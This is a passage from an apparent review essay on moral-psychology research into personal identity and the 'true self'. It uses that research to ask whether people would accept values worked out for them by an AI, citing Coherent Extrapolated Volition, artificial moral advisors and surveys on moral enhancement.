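All of these participants were imagining a change. *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2015) instead surveyed 248 people, recruited through online support groups, who knew someone with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral conduct, making people dishonest, tactless or indifferent to others. Alzheimer's disease is best known for destroying memory. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly impairs movement, so it served as a comparison. About three-quarters of the respondents were describing a spouse or partner, and on average they had first noticed symptoms eight years earlier.

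| Average answer | ALS (58 patients) | Alzheimer's (114) | Frontotemporal (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath (1–5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Ever seems like a stranger (1–4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How deep the changes go (0–100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Illness impairs daily functioning (1–5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

On a combined measure of identity change, frontotemporal dementia scored higher than ALS (Cohen's *d* = 1.54) and Alzheimer's (*d* = 0.45). The last row shows that differences in disability do not explain these gaps.

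Patients with the same diagnosis can have very different symptoms, so the researchers also analysed the symptoms directly. Respondents rated how much the patient had changed on fifteen moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, and fifteen traits with little moral content, such as curiosity and humour. They also rated memory loss, language problems, depression and difficulty with movement. The researchers then estimated how well each kind of change predicted perceived identity change, holding the others constant. The coefficients are in standard deviations, so 0.5 would mean that a patient one standard deviation higher on a symptom was half a standard deviation higher on perceived identity change.

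Moral change had a coefficient of 0.73, language problems had a coefficient of 0.15, and nothing else had a detectable effect. The paper's summary therefore says that amnesia has "no measurable impact" on identity. Among the Alzheimer's families alone, however, the coefficient was 0.28 for amnesia and a little over 0.5 for moral change. With 114 families, the researchers could not distinguish 0.28 from chance, but they also could not rule out a moderate effect of amnesia.

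The study is valuable because the respondents knew the patients intimately. But the same person supplied both ratings, a weakness the vignettes don't have. A wife who feels that her husband has gone may remember him as kinder than he was, and then report more moral change. The diseases also tend to make people worse, so the study doesn't show how a family would describe someone who had become gentler.

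### Does it matter whether others share the belief?

Changing one's mind about abortion is also a moral change, but a much less drastic one than losing one's conscience. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017), in *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, compared moral beliefs that nearly everyone shares with disputed ones. They asked 103 adults to imagine a pill that changed a single belief, memory or preference, in themselves and in a stranger called Chris.

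| What the pill changes | Change to oneself (0–100) | Change to Chris (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Widely shared moral beliefs, such as about murder | 41.5 | 43.4 |
| Memories | 35.5 | 35.9 |
| Disputed moral beliefs, such as about abortion | 35.1 | 35.9 |
| Preferences, such as a favourite colour | 27.9 | 27.3 |

Changes to disputed moral beliefs did not make a person seem more different than changes to memories did. Changes to widely shared moral beliefs were rated higher than changes to memories, but the difference was not reliable after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. All the averages fell below the midpoint of the scale, so participants thought that a person who had changed one belief, even about murder, would remain more the same than different.

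Heiphetz and colleagues argue that widely shared moral beliefs matter more to identity than disputed ones because changing them would affect a person's relationships more. Nearly everyone in a community agrees that murder is wrong, for example, so someone who stopped thinking so would alienate the others. In their second study, the more participants expected a change to affect their relationships, the more they thought it would change identity. In the third, this expectation statistically explained part of the difference between shared and disputed beliefs.

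Some of the gap could also have a simpler explanation, if people react more strongly to moral decline than to moral improvement. The question did not say which way the belief would change. Someone who changes his mind about murder can only get worse, whereas someone who changes his mind about abortion might come to agree with the participant.

The disputed beliefs are probably the more useful comparison for AI, because a chat assistant is much more likely to change a user's opinion about immigration or eating meat than to persuade him that murder is acceptable. Going by these figures, people would think this changed him about as much as a change in memory would. A lasting change in how he treats people, like the manager's, is closer to the traits in the earlier studies and might seem to change him more.

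### Why would curing a psychopath change him so much?

People react more strongly to moral decline than to moral improvement, at least when asked whether someone is still the same person. In 2015 the philosopher Kevin Tobia published an experiment based on Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker whose friends found him "no longer Gage" after an iron bar went through his skull. Knobe describes the experiment in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*. In one story, an extremely kind Phineas becomes cruel after the accident, and in the other, an extremely cruel Phineas becomes kind. Participants said whether the man after the accident was Phineas or "not Phineas at all". Their average answer was near the middle of the scale when he had become cruel, but they leaned towards saying he was still Phineas when he had become kind.

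This fits the belief in a good true self. If kindness was always underneath, the accident that made Phineas kind only let it out.

The pill study seems to contradict the idea that improvement has little effect on identity. Among the moral items, removing psychopathy, which makes a person better, had the highest score, at 73.6. Removing empathy, which makes a person worse, scored only 64.3. The seven items in which the pill removes a fault also average higher than the five in which it removes a virtue, at 62.4 and 58.2. The study of the old friend found the expected order, with 64.9 for changes for the worse and 59.7 for improvements, but the gap is small. Strohminger and Nichols did not choose the items for this comparison, and psychopathy is much more serious than politeness, so we shouldn't read much into a few points either way. Still, removing psychopathy should not have the highest score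 if improvement has little effect on identity.

Knobe's account helps to explain how both results could be right. He begins with a physics professor who runs experiments and writes papers but clings to a theory against all the evidence. People agree that in one sense she is a scientist, but that she is not truly one when they think about what being a scientist really means. Philosophers call a concept with two sets of criteria like this a dual-character concept. The first set concerns fairly superficial facts, such as what she does all day. The second concerns what Knobe calls characteristic values, meaning what science is really about.

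He proposes that people use a person's name in the same way. In the first sense, the man who leaves hospital is obviously Phineas, and he still owns Phineas's money. In the second sense, he is Phineas only if he lives up to what Phineas really stood for. If Phineas was kind and turns cruel, he fails this test, which is why people are tempted to say that he isn't really Phineas any more.

Living up to characteristic values is different from staying the same. A reformed science, with less fraud and more openness, would be less like contemporary science but might embody the values of science better. In the same way, a person can become less like his former self but closer to the values that characterized him. A cured psychopath is very different from before because he has lost a trait that affected nearly everything he did. Someone who thinks he was a decent man underneath can accept this and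 still say that he is now more truly himself.

Participants in the two studies made different judgements. The pill scale ran from "the same person as before" to "completely different now", which encourages people to estimate how much someone has changed. Tobia asked whether the man was Phineas at all. Someone could give a high score on the pill scale and still answer yes to Tobia's question. One of the manager's colleagues could therefore consistently believe that the AI adviser has changed him a great deal and that he has finally become himself.

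Knobe tested part of this account on 205 people. They read one of Tobia's stories and rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement with a sentence that called the man clearly still Phineas in one sense but ultimately "not truly Phineas at all". Agreement averaged 5.5 when Phineas had become cruel and 4.6 when he had become kind (*d* of about 0.6). Answers about the kind Phineas varied widely. Knobe suggests that people disagree about what a cruel man is really like, with some taking the cruelty at face value and others assuming that he was good deep down.

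An average of 4.6 is still above the midpoint, so even when Phineas had improved, people leaned slightly towards saying that he was ultimately not Phineas. On Tobia's plainer question, they had leaned the other way. The long sentence may have encouraged agreement, because anyone who accepted its first half had already agreed with part of it. It would be too strong to say that people simply see improvement as leaving the real person in place.

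Psychopaths may also be a special case. Strohminger suggested that people might not credit them with a good true self. If so, people would see a pill that cures psychopathy as removing the person's true self, which would explain the high score without a second sense. Asking the same participants both questions about the same cured psychopath would separate the two explanations, but neither Knobe nor Strohminger and Nichols did this.

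### Are people really judging identity?

The 2014 paper was presented as a study of numerical identity, meaning whether someone remains the same individual. In *Nothing Personal* (2018), the psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object that many experiments of this kind fail to separate identity from similarity. The two are easy to confuse because "a different person" can mean either another individual or the same individual with a changed character. People who call Jim a different person after he loses his conscience would still treat him as the same individual.

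De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues replied later that year in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*. Their main argument is that nice Bob turning nasty and nasty Bob turning nice are equally large changes, so people who judged identity by similarity alone would answer the same way in both cases, and they don't. They add that in their own data, participants' belief in a good essence explained their answers about identity, while their ratings of similarity did not. Passports and taxes, they say, are matters of legal identity, which follows the body and its history. In their view, relatives who say that a patient has gone mean it, and feel that only a shell remains.

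In *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, Starmans and Bloom reply to their critics. They accept that improvement seems to change a person less than decline does, and they accept the critics' explanation that when someone becomes good, people see a true self that was already there. But they argue that a larger change does not mean that a person who becomes bad has ceased to exist. Someone can think kindness is the most important thing about Bob without thinking that he would cease to exist if he lost it. They also point out that people say "I'm just not myself today" without meaning it literally.

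Their answer on legal identity is that it depends at least partly on ordinary judgements about who someone is. If Bob died and surgeons put Fred's brain into Bob's body, the survivor would look like Bob, but we would give him a new name and new papers. Nobody proposes new papers for a man who has become cruel, most likely because nobody thinks he is a new individual.

In *The moral self and moral duties*, Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) looked for evidence in what people think they owe to someone who has changed. We have duties to a partner or parent that we don't have to strangers. If participants believe that a loved one is really gone, they should think those duties are weaker, but not if they believe the person has only become less similar to who they were.

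In the first of two studies, 290 Americans imagined that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone close to them. Depending on the version, the two patients had not changed mentally, had lost all their memories or had lost their moral conscience. Both then fell fatally ill, and there was only enough medicine for one. In the second study, 288 people instead decided whether to give up work and nurse one of the patients at home.

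| Share of participants | No mental change | Lost memories | Lost conscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study: neither patient is my loved one | 18% | 32% | 40% |
| First study: would save neither | 7% | 5% | 23% |
| Second study: neither patient is my loved one | 26% | 31% | 33% |
| Second study: would care for neither | 16% | 28% | 32% |

The first study came out roughly as Everett and colleagues expected, but the second did not. Ratings of identity hardly differed among the three versions, so the moral-self effect did not appear. Losing one's memories and losing one's conscience weakened the duty to care by about the same amount. The researchers had preregistered this study and could not explain the result.

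Even the first study gives weaker support than it seems to. The patients without a conscience showed no emotion when the scientist threatened to torture people they used to love. A participant might decline to save such a man because he seems dangerous, even with no doubt about who he is. Duties can also change just because someone has become less like his earlier self. Knobe cites research in which people were less inclined to punish an offender who had changed a great deal since the offence, though they presumably still thought he was the person who committed it. When the loved one had lost his conscience, 67 per cent of participants would still have saved the patient with his brain, although only 51 per cent had identified that patient as him.

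Everett and colleagues also doubt that identity and similarity can be completely separated. They cite the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters is how strongly a person's memories, character and attitudes connect with those of an earlier person, which is a matter of degree. But Parfit's view is about what we should care about, so one can accept it and still think that Jim without his conscience is numerically Jim.

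Another study of practical consequences suggests the opposite. Knobe describes an experiment by Brian Earp, Stephen Latham and Tobia about Robin, who signs a document refusing resuscitation and later develops dementia. In one version the dementia removes her good moral traits, and in the other her bad ones. If people thought the original Robin had disappeared in the first case, they should have been less willing to let her document bind the doctors than in the second, but they were not. Knobe takes this as evidence that "she isn't really Robin any more" expresses a sense that she is failing to be herself, and has nothing to do with whether her earlier decisions still count.

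The most direct test uses Lithuanian, which avoids the ambiguity by having one phrase, *tas pats*, for being the very same individual and another, *toks pats*, for being the same in kind. Earlier work had shown that Lithuanians who saw both phrases were more willing to say that someone who had lost his memories was still the same person. Dranseika, Nichols and Strohminger (2023), in *Which kind of sameness?*, then used this distinction to test moral change. They found that people who call a morally altered person very different mean that his qualities have changed but he is still the same individual. Two of the three had written the 2014 paper, so they were correcting their own earlier reading.

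Schwenkler and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in two preregistered studies, reported in *One but not the same*. Instead of relying on the phrase "same person", they looked at how people use names and pronouns for someone who has changed. They found no evidence that the kind of change or its direction affected whether people saw the changed person as the same individual.

Starmans and Bloom were therefore right about numerical identity. The moral-self effect still shows which changes people think transform someone most, and such changes can matter a great deal to those around him. In the dementia study, moral change predicted how far the relationship between patient and respondent had deteriorated, with a coefficient of 0.59. The direct link fell to 0.06 in a model that included whether the patient still seemed the same person. A model in which a failing relationship makes someone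 seem different fitted less well, though a single survey can't establish which came first. But the respondents were reporting that a marriage or family tie had got worse, so they evidently still took the patient to be the person they had married or grown up with.

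## Would people see values worked out by an AI as their own?

Phineas, Jim and the dementia patients had already changed when other people judged them. An AI that works out someone's extrapolated values would instead present her with a value she doesn't yet hold. To see it as her own, she would have to believe it was in some sense already in her. The good-true-self effect shows that people readily believe this about strangers who change for the better. How the AI arrived at its prediction may affect whether they would believe the same about themselves.

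### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he proposes that a very powerful AI should extrapolate the volition of all humankind and act on the result. He explains "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's volition is for box B, because it has the diamond he wants.

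His definition adds conditions to this simple case. The AI works out what people would want if they "knew more", which covers the diamond example, and if they "thought faster", which includes thinking better. For example, someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week's thought.

The next clause concerns what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but rationalises the decision by saying that Steve hurts others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If he hated less, his own plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

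People also influence one another as they develop, so the AI should work out what they would want if they "had grown up farther together", rather than what each would conclude alone. It acts where the extrapolation converges, and leaves options open where humanity's future decisions are unpredictable. It also acts where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". This differs from a majority vote, because a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent.

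The last two clauses apply the procedure to itself. A desire counts only if the person would want it to count, and the AI may rewrite or replace the whole procedure if people's extrapolated volition favours that. If people turned out not to want an AI to act on their extrapolated volition at all, the system would shut down.

Yudkowsky measures the distance of an extrapolation by how hard the answer would be to explain to the person as he is now. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument, but the answer would then seem obvious. At a long distance, he would find the answer incomprehensible. The diamond is a short-distance case, and sparing Steve is a medium-distance one.

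Yudkowsky did not think people should extrapolate each other very far. A friend should go no further than Fred would readily agree to, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of meddling for others' own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky suggested different precautions for an AI. People's distant future selves would have considerable power to warn against something people would come to regret, but much less power to make them do something they could not understand.

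Two days after writing the essay, he considered it obsolete. He thought he had confused a procedure for asking humanity what it wants with a description of a pleasant world to live in, and decided that the rules about distant selves belonged mainly to the description. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the main problems with the proposal are that it would be extremely hard to build and that human values may not converge.

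### An adviser that starts from the user's own principles

*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), proposes something much smaller, closer to a phone app. Their model comes from Roderick Firth, who explained moral statements in terms of how an ideal observer would react. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, has no personal interest in the outcome, feels no emotion, judges consistently and is otherwise a normal human being. Critics objected that nobody fits this description.

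The artificial moral advisor would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. It would look only for facts relevant to the user's own standards, so its advice would always have the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". For example, it would direct a user who cares about farm animals to a restaurant that avoids intensively farmed meat. A user who can't state any principles would answer questions about particular cases, and the software would work out rules from the answers. Someone who wants to be a good Catholic could choose a version programmed by Catholic experts. Built-in filters would keep it from advising anyone to kill or steal.

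Some of the advice would be unwelcome. The software might tell a committed utilitarian, who believes in doing as much good as possible for everyone impartially, to give away half her income. She might decide that she ought to give more, settle for a third, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian after all. Philosophers call a settled balance between principles and particular judgements reflective equilibrium, and Giubilini and Savulescu think the adviser would help people reach it. They argue that it would strengthen autonomy by helping people live by their own standards. But they also hope it would move users towards less relativistic moral views and act as an adviser "and perhaps even persuader". These aims are harder to reconcile with autonomy if the user only asked for help following her existing principles.

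Engineers can already attempt this kind of system. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) describes one that combines several language models.

### What both proposals assume

Both proposals give authority to a judgement the person has not made. Fred never chose box B, and the diner never compared the farms. The proposals assume that what someone would want after ideal reflection should count for that person now.

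A person can approve of a value change by the standards they held before it (prior endorsement) or by the standards they hold after it (later endorsement). Fred gives something like both, since he wants a diamond now and will be glad to have it afterwards. The further an extrapolation goes, the more it relies on later endorsement, which the AI can only predict.

Philosophers can defend this assumption even if no one else shares it, but public acceptance may depend on how many people do. The relevant experiments show which of a person's conflicting wishes people take to be the real one. None of them involved an AI extrapolating anyone's values, so they provide only indirect evidence about extrapolation.

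### Does wishing to be different make a value one's own?

Fred's volition excludes his plan to kill Steve partly because Fred wishes he were free of hatred. A wish about one's own wishes is a second-order desire, and many philosophers since Harry Frankfurt have used such desires to explain which wishes really belong to a person. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, argues that ordinary people don't use second-order desires to decide this.

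Knobe describes a woman named Sandra who is addicted to heroin. She craves another dose but wishes she didn't, and many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. In a reversed version, Sandra has a strong aversion to heroin but wishes she didn't, because all her friends use it and she wants to fit in. People tend to count the aversion as part of her true self, even though she rejects it just as she rejected the craving. He concludes that people exclude the craving because they think heroin is bad, not because Sandra rejects it.

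A third version removes the moral difference. Sandra is a student who loves one subject and stays up at night reading about it, but whenever she reflects, she concludes that she should study another. She wishes she could stop wanting to study the first. Knobe says that most people see the unreflective desire as more truly hers, but he gives no figures.

He does have data on the moral cases, from experiments he ran with Newman and colleagues. For the two stories about Jim's unwanted pull, 54 students rated their agreement that his true self was drawing him that way, from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree). The average was 4.07 when the pull was towards racial equality and 5.63 when it was towards discrimination. Jim rejected the pull in both stories, so his second-order desire can't explain the difference. But both averages are within a point of the scale's midpoint, so the students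 were not very confident either way.

In the experiment on praise and blame, 327 people read about a good or bad act, done either deliberately or on impulse, and rated two things from 1 to 9.

| Average rating | Good, deliberate | Good, impulsive | Bad, deliberate | Bad, impulsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act reflected his true self | 7.18 | 7.14 | 7.11 | 6.11 |
| He wanted to have the impulse | 6.76 | 5.53 | 6.18 | 4.81 |

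Participants thought that a man who acted impulsively had wanted the impulse less, by 1.2 points for good acts and 1.4 for bad ones. If second-order desires determined the true self, the ratings in the first row should also have fallen for both good and bad acts. They fell by one point for bad acts but hardly at all for good ones.

This supports Knobe's view of the true self, but it is less clear that beliefs about someone's true self affect judgments about what they value. Telling participants that a man was fundamentally good rather than evil made almost no difference to whether they thought he valued discrimination (*d* = 0.10, too small to distinguish from chance with about 140 people).

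The results raise a difficulty for Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wish we were. The Jim who believes in discrimination wishes he could stop feeling drawn to equality. Taken alone, the clause would remove that pull, which observers tend to see as the real Jim. Yudkowsky's other clauses might preserve the pull, because a Jim who knew more and had grown up among different people might no longer want to lose it. Observers would then probably accept the result as Jim's own, but mainly because they agree with it.

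### Is gut feeling more authentic than careful thought?

Knobe's student suggests that people favour feeling over reflection when nothing moral is at stake. According to Live Science's *When You Go with Your Gut, You Feel Like You*, Sam Maglio and Taly Reich tested this by having 90 Toronto residents choose between two DVD players, after telling each to go with their gut, to deliberate, or just to choose. Those who went with their gut felt more strongly than the deliberators that the choice reflected their true selves. Those told just to choose answered like the deliberators.

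In another of their experiments, 60 students picked a restaurant and could then give the email addresses of friends and family, supposedly so that the researchers could send them a coupon. Of those who chose by gut feeling, 57 per cent gave at least one address, compared with 30 per cent of those who deliberated. If the groups were equal in size, that is 17 people against 9, which is weak evidence about behaviour. An experiment with 215 people also showed that choosing by feeling is not the only way to become more certain of a choice. Telling participants that where people live reflects who they are made them more certain of their choice of apartment, however they had made it.

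Oktar and Lombrozo, in *Deciding to be Authentic*, studied more serious decisions. They gave each of the 654 people in their first experiment one of twelve kinds of choice. In the romance version, you meet Alex and Taylor at a café and feel in your gut that Alex is right for you. You then spend an afternoon with a relationship counsellor, listing and weighting what matters to you in a partner. Alex scores as a 35 per cent match and Taylor as a 65 per cent match. You are convinced that the scores are accurate and that more time would change neither your feelings nor your analysis.

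Participants in the experiment could not have preferred the gut choice just to save effort, because the analysis was already finished. An AI that worked out people's values for them would put them in a similar position, since they would get the result of reflection without having to reflect.

Participants recommended intuition more for some choices, such as those about romance, than for others, such as investments. Averaged over all twelve choices, they thought people should rely more on deliberation (5.03 out of 7) than on intuition (4.25). They also said they relied on intuition more than they should. So people have no general objection to letting analysis overrule a feeling.

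Authenticity helps to explain where people do object. In a second experiment, with 555 people, intuitive choices seemed both more authentic and more committed than deliberate ones. Across kinds of decision, only the difference in authenticity varied in line with where people recommended intuition. The last two experiments, with 177 and 526 people, varied how important it was for a decision to be authentic. When it was important, participants recommended intuition more strongly but did not recommend deliberation any less. They also agreed less that the decision-maker should follow a recommendation from a human expert or an AI. They resisted taking the answer from someone or something else.

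Oktar and Lombrozo mention a possible justification from the philosopher L. A. Paul. Someone who relies on experts when deciding whether to have a child may learn which choice is best without really understanding why. An accurate prediction of a person's future values would have the same limitation.

People also differ in how far they identify with their feelings. *True to which self?* (Kokkoris et al., 2019) reports two pilot studies and nine main studies, with 3,264 people in total, on decisions to resist or give in to temptation. The more people relied on reason instead of feelings, the more satisfied they were with having resisted, because resisting felt true to themselves. Their level of self-control and how they usually acted did not fully explain this. People who rely on reason might also recognise themselves in a reflective judgement that goes against what they feel. But the participants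 had reached these decisions themselves, and a judgement supplied by an AI might not feel the same.

### What if the head or the heart is wrong?

Feeling seems to have much less influence than morality. In a study reported in the supplemental materials for *The Head, Heart, and Soul*, 1,199 people read stories in which someone's gut and head disagreed about whether to do something. Four of the eight acts were neutral, such as buying a sandwich, and four were wrong, such as stealing one. Participants rated whether the person truly preferred to do the act, on a scale where 4 meant no true preference.

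The average was 3.44 when gut feeling favoured the act and 3.18 when deliberation did (*d* = 0.18), and this difference appeared only when the deliberative option came first. The wrongness of the act had an effect about five times as large, with averages of 3.98 for neutral acts and 2.63 for wrong ones (*d* = 0.91). That effect was larger when participants imagined themselves in the story instead of someone else.

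Participants also said what revealed the person's true preference. The percentages below are estimates from a statistical model that leaves out participants who saw no true preference.

| Type of story | The gut reveals it | The head reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral act | 54.5% | 42.5% |
| The gut favours a wrong act | 14.6% | 51.2% |
| The head favours a wrong act | 45.9% | 14.7% |

For neutral acts, the difference could be due to chance, so Knobe's claim about the student may overstate how strongly people side with feeling. For wrong acts, people tended to name whichever of the two opposed the act. Only about a third said the true preference was the right one.

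The researchers then asked another 200 people what generally reveals someone's true preference in a moral decision. Fifty-six per cent chose gut instinct, 30 per cent careful thought and 11.5 per cent whatever is good or right. People therefore describe poorly how they recognise a true preference. A survey asking whether they trust feeling or reflection to reveal their real values would probably not predict which extrapolated values they would accept.

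### Can beauty matter as much as goodness?

Most of these stories contrast a moral act with an immoral one, but much of what people care about is neither moral nor immoral. *People can find their true selves outside moral pursuits* reports four preregistered studies with 2,911 people, who preferred a life that balances several kinds of value to one devoted to moral excellence. Participants judged that losing an aesthetic quality affected the true self no differently than losing a moral one. When comparing whole ways of life, they sometimes thought that pursuing aesthetic excellence brought a person closer to the true self than pursuing moral excellence did, partly because the aesthetic pursuit seemed less bound by rules. An earlier version of the paper made this last claim without the word "sometimes", so the evidence for it is probably mixed.

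This seems to conflict with the study of the old friend, in which moral changes scored about twice as high as changes in preferences. The two findings may be compatible if serious devotion to music or painting matters more than an ordinary preference. Finding no difference doesn't prove that the two kinds of loss are equal. Still, an AI that assumed that the more moral life is always the more authentic one would go beyond the evidence.

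### A family tradition

Elena's family meets every January on her grandparents' farm to slaughter a pig and make sausages. She loves the cold morning, the old songs and the aunt who lets nobody else season the meat. Her AI assistant, drawing on years of her conversations, predicts that she would stop going if she learned more about pigs and thought about it for a few years. Suppose the prediction is correct.

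Coherent extrapolated volition might never deal with such a case, because Yudkowsky thought humanity's volition should choose a small set of background rules and not manage every detail of people's lives. But such a case could easily arise with a personal adviser.

If Elena has been uneasy for years and looks away when the pig dies, the prediction agrees with something she already believes. In *The Head, Heart, and Soul*, people tended to trust reason when their gut feeling favoured a wrong act, so she would probably say that she really wants to give up the slaughter and that only nostalgia keeps her doing it. This is more likely if she generally relies on reason, as the people who felt authentic when resisting temptation did. It may also help if the assistant can show that its conclusion follows from what she has told it about animals, as Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would.

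But Elena may have no such doubts. She may think that the slaughter is an honest way to eat meat and that keeping it up honours her grandparents. Because people tend to see whatever they think is good as part of the true self, she would then see the tradition as part of hers, and a future Elena who gave it up would seem to have lost something. Telling her that she will approve later is unlikely to persuade her, because she judges that later approval by the values she has now. Other people would also disagree about who the real Elena is, so a vegetarian friend might recognise her in the prediction while her aunt recognises her in the woman who makes sausages now.

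Several findings suggest she would reject the prediction even if she were morally undecided. Her attachment has a slight advantage because it is a feeling. Family traditions, which Oktar and Lombrozo did not ask about, are probably more like romance than investment, so she may think the decision should be authentic and be less willing to take an AI's word. The songs and the cooking also matter apart from any moral question, and a life without them might seem kinder but less her own. Giving up the tradition could also strain her family ties, and Heiphetz and colleagues found that people expect a change to alter someone more when it would affect that person's relationships.

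It might not help if Elena had once told the assistant that she wished she were less sentimental about the farm. That wish would carry some weight under Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wish we were, but if Knobe is right, other people would give it very little unless they also disapproved of her sentimentality.

If Elena is already uneasy, the assistant changes her values only slightly and tells her little that she didn't suspect. If she is content, it could tell her something new, but she is then much less likely to recognise the value as hers. Just as Fred could be helped by letting him look inside the boxes, the assistant could show Elena how pigs live and die. If she changed her mind, she would at least understand her reasons, which would partly address Paul's concern. But the assistant could not give her the years of reflection in advance, and without them she might look at the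 same facts and still go to the farm in January.

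## Do people accept technologies that change moral character?

For nearly two decades, researchers have asked people whether they would use drugs and devices to improve traits ranging from memory to kindness. Using them to improve someone's moral traits or judgement is called moral enhancement. These surveys are the closest older evidence on value-changing AI, because they also concern technologies that deliberately change a trait and that people are free to refuse. Elena's case differs in that she could ignore her assistant's prediction and go on making sausages, while someone who takes a drug to become gentler has agreed to the change itself.

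The comparison is limited because an AI adviser, unlike a drug, usually gives reasons, and because most of the traits in these surveys aren't moral ones. The surveys also record only what people say they would accept, since no drug is sold to make people kinder. Some existing drugs may still affect moral conduct. Kappes, Cohn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond attention*, found that methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin, made healthy adults less dishonest. Students who take it to concentrate probably don't think of it as moral enhancement.

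### Would people take a pill to become kinder?

*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies on whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. Participants first rated how fundamental 19 traits are to personal identity. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), kindness ranked highest, and the rest of the top four were empathy, self-confidence and mood. Reflexes ranked lowest, with rote memory and wakefulness just above. Kindness ranking first fits the moral-self effect, but emotional traits with little moral content were close behind.

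For each trait, participants in the first study said whether they would take a pill to improve it, wished they were better at it but would not take a pill, or did not wish to be better. They were much more reluctant to take pills for traits that people consider fundamental. For example, they were less willing to enhance their social comfort than their concentration.

Many people who refused a pill would have liked the result. The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog, took the results to mean roughly that people don't want to be kinder, but Philosophy, et cetera's *Wanting to Improve (but not artificially)* (2009) corrected him with details from the paper. A lack of any wish to improve accounted for only 25 per cent of the reluctance across all traits, while fear of changing "who I fundamentally am" accounted for 40 per cent. This fear was more common the more fundamental the trait, with an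 almost perfect correlation. Part of that correlation is built in, because the reason and the rating both concern what is fundamental to a person.

People who wouldn't take an enhancement themselves didn't necessarily want to stop others from taking it. How morally acceptable people found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves. According to Mind Hacks, when people thought about banning enhancements, they worried about competition and fairness, not identity.

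Riis and colleagues also tested advertising taglines that presented a drug as either enhancing or enabling the fundamental self. The enabling taglines made people more interested in enhancing a fundamental trait and eliminated the preference for enhancing less fundamental ones. The drug would have the same effect on the body either way, so at least some of the reluctance depended on whether people thought it would replace part of them or bring out something already there.

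This helps explain a puzzle about the good-true-self effect. If people tend to see moral improvement as the true self emerging, a kindness pill should seem like a way to become who they really are. But in the standard stories, readers learn only that Omar used to mistreat people and now respects them, and have to imagine why he changed. With a pill, they know the cause came from outside. An enabling tagline presents the pill as playing a smaller role, so people can still think the kindness was there all along.

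### Changing oneself and changing other people

Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (2018), in *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair*, asked similar questions about brain stimulation. They described a fictional device called Ceremode that improves one mental function at a time without side effects. They took the eight traits most "core" to identity from the earlier list, including kindness, empathy and mood, and the eight most "peripheral", including reflexes and concentration. About half of the 894 people in the final sample rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to use the device on themselves, and the rest answered about other people. Everyone considered both enhancing healthy people and repairing functions after a brain injury.

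The researchers predicted in their preregistration that people would be less willing to change core traits than peripheral ones. This prediction failed on average, with a difference of only 0.006 points. People preferred repair to enhancement by 0.40 points, and were 0.13 points more willing to use the device on others than on themselves.

However, the average for core traits combines two opposite patterns. People who answered about others were 0.18 points more willing to change core traits than peripheral ones, whereas people who answered about themselves were about 0.17 points less willing. Riis and colleagues asked only about people's own traits, so the reluctance they found did reappear on the comparable question, though it was small. Medaglia and colleagues report that they did not find it and suggest that people may think differently about drugs and brain stimulation, but their own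 estimates make that explanation largely unnecessary.

The preference for changing others also depended on the device's purpose. The figures below are sums of estimates from the study's statistical model, so they are approximate.

| Use of the device | Extra willingness to use it on others instead of oneself |
|---|---|
| Repairing a core trait | 0.54 |
| Repairing a peripheral trait | 0.19 |
| Enhancing a core trait | 0.07 |
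| Enhancing a peripheral trait | −0.28 |

People were most willing to support repairing core traits in others. Medaglia and colleagues suggest participants may have wanted to give injured people back their true selves. This would be consistent with the worry about identity, because a device that restores a patient's lost kindness makes her more like the person her family remembers. For healthy people, the preference for changing others' core traits almost vanished, so the study gives little reason to think the public is keen to improve strangers' characters.

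Participants also had to imagine that the device was in short supply and to use the whole scale, so their ratings partly reflect priorities. Someone who gave a low rating to enhancing her own kindness may not have objected to it, but just thought that a patient needed the device more. In addition, only two of the eight core traits, kindness and empathy, are clearly moral.

People were more willing to change others than themselves, although they rated changing themselves as slightly more morally acceptable. Across all the uses, however, each extra point of moral acceptability was associated with 0.16 more points of willingness, a link that Riis and colleagues had not found for drugs. The acceptability questions always came last, so they can't have influenced the earlier answers. Asking people to think about morality first may make them more cautious. *Moral Framing and Mechanisms Influence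 Public Willingness to Optimize Cognition*, a follow-up by Haslam, Yaden and Medaglia with 1,328 people, found that thinking morally made people less willing to improve cognition by any method, and that support fell most for brain stimulation.

### Would people prefer an AI adviser to a brain implant?

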